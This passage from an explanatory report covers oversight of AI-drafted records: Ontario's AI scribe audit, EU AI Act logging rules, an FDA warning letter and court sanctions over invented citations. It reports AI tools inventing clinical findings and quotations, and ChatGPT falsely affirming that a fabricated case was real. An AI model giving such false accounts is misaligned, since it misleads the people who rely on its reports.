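During the selection, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between patients and health professionals. The vendors returned the notes that their products generated, and medical professionals compared them with the recordings. The auditor did not run these tests, but went through the evaluators' comments:

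| Error in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details of mental health problems missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Such details missing in both tests | 6 |

All 20 products made at least one of these types of error. The invented content included the statement "no masses found", which nobody had discussed, and therapy referrals that nobody had proposed.

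The last two rows of the table also show how counting rules change a result. The auditor's chart of inaccuracies uses the figure of 6, so a summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, gives 30% for incomplete notes. However, 85% of products missed something important in at least one of the two tests.

Two recordings are far too few to estimate how often any of these products makes errors. Because all 20 products worked from the same recordings, a single mumbled drug name could account for many of the 12 wrong drugs. The C.D. Howe Institute notes that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and the products may have improved since.

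The scoring is harder to excuse. These are some of the criteria:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total for approval, with no minimum for any criterion. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy and the average for every other criterion would have been approved with 393 points.

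The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias, and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but refused to change the weights, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria together gave these matters appropriate weight. The minimum scores are probably the more useful change. If accuracy had been worth 40 points instead of 20, and the pass mark had stayed at 70% of the total, a vendor would have needed 385 points, so the one with 393 points and no accurate notes would still have passed.

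The vendors also produced their test notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor raised the risk that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, but did not accuse any vendor of doing so. If a product makes a serious error in half its notes, and the errors are independent, a vendor that generates five notes has a 97% chance of getting at least one without a serious error. Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations in future.

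Supply Ontario's evaluators had therefore already found and recorded errors in every approved product. The outside auditors, who had no part in the decision, added an account of how little those errors had counted in it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists in detail what to log only for certain systems that identify people by their physical features. For other systems, a log could meet the general requirement without including the AI's unedited draft.

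Companies that supply or use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. In the planning example, a log kept for only six months would have been gone long before the neighbour complained.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not set a minimum rate at which they must detect errors.

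None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July.

Many record-keeping tools may never be covered. In the listed areas, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its introductory text gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes copying old planning decisions into a table. For health care, the law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the European Commission has consulted on draft guidelines with examples of which systems count as high-risk.

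Draft rules for medicine manufacturers are stricter. *Annex 22*, which PIC/S (an international network of medicines inspectors) drew up with the European Medicines Agency, would add rules on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. It says factories should not use language models where the models could directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

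Under the draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output should also monitor that person's performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. A model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how many errors its staff used to make. These provisions apply to simpler models that always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers using language models "may" consider them.

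Consultation on the draft annex closed in October 2025, and no final text had been adopted by 5 August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI services to drug makers. The European Medicines Agency aims to send a final text to the Commission by the end of 2026, according to *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The final text may be milder than the draft, because many respondents objected to a categorical ban on language models, as GMP Publishing reported from an industry conference. A revised chapter on documentation is due at the same time. It would require documents in any form, including audio and video, to stay complete and readable throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission.

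### A warning letter to a drug maker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied existing manufacturing rules to AI-written documents. It sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

According to the letter, the company violated a rule on the duties of a manufacturer's quality control unit by not reviewing those documents. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in that unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work.

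The inspectors also found that the company had not validated its manufacturing process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably produces the intended product. The owner replied that she had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never told her. Checking each statement in the AI's documents would not have revealed this omission, because the reviewer had to know the rules from another source.

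Besides the firm's use of AI, the FDA cited insects and filth in the building and products released without tests for harmful microbes. The letter sets out the agency's findings and is not a court ruling. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes a lawyer who said the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI.

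### California's police reports and AI auditors

A California law on police reports, Senate Bill 524, comes closer than the EU's AI Act to requiring a full audit trail. Since January 2026, police have had to disclose in a report if it was written partly or wholly with AI, and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio the AI used.

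A defence lawyer can use the draft and the footage to find out whether a damaging sentence came from the officer or the software. But the minimum trail does not include the prompt, so it might be hard to explain why the software wrote that sentence.

California has also passed a law on the people who audit AI systems. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law, which bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 unless they have joined a public register. Covered audits are those that assess the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A hospital that samples its own AI-drafted notes would not need a registered auditor.

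Under the law, registered auditors must not audit systems that they helped to design or operate. They must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. Their reports must describe anything in scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. This last rule could prevent much confusion, because an auditor who had seen only notes that the vendor generated out of sight, as in Ontario, would have to say so.

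Registration does not test an auditor's competence, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed. The law doesn't require any company to have an audit. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2026 together with Senate Bill 813, which covers independent organisations that check AI systems against state law. A policy analyst told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

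### Invented court cases and the person who signs

Courts have already ruled on who is responsible when a signed document contains something a model made up. A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its claims have support.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases, and the two lawyers made things worse by standing by the cases after the other side questioned them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

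In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer drafted his opening brief himself, had ChatGPT improve it and ran the result through other AI tools to look for errors. After those checks, 21 of its 23 quotations were still invented, and he filed it without rereading it. The appeals court fined him $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the invented quotations either.

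In both cases, the people who filed the document remained responsible for it, regardless of what the software had done or how they had checked it. They also skipped an easy check, since a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists.

### Whether a signature adds scrutiny

Many signers have a harder job than that. The council officer in the earlier example has 36 seconds to check each planning decision. She will miss errors, and the log will have her name next to every one. The council can then say that a person reviewed each row, although its schedule made a proper review impossible.

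The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. A signature box would not have given the doctors in the earlier study of replies to patients any new information about the errors they missed.

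Defenders of signatures can reply that somebody has to be able to refuse to sign. A person who will answer for a record has a reason to ask for more time, or to reject a tool that makes too many errors. When nobody signs, each person can assume somebody else checked. Signatures also let investigators know whom to question about a record.

This reply is convincing only if the signer really can refuse, and has the source and enough time to use it. Otherwise, it is fairer to hold the organisation responsible, since it chose the tool and set the schedule. In its letter to Purolea's owner, the FDA told her that she was responsible for the quality of her drugs even if contractors made them.

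An audit trail can help tell these situations apart. If the log has 1,000 approvals in an hour, the officer did not read the scans, and her manager could have seen that the same day. Longer times are weaker evidence, because a page can be open while the officer is away from her desk. Planted errors would be a better test of whether she is reading.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether this is feasible. None of the studies of reviewers discussed earlier compared people who had to confirm their review with people who didn't, so the effect on errors is unknown. Ontario could measure it fairly cheaply by turning the feature on in half of its clinics, keeping the unedited drafts in all of them, and comparing how many errors doctors removed in each group.
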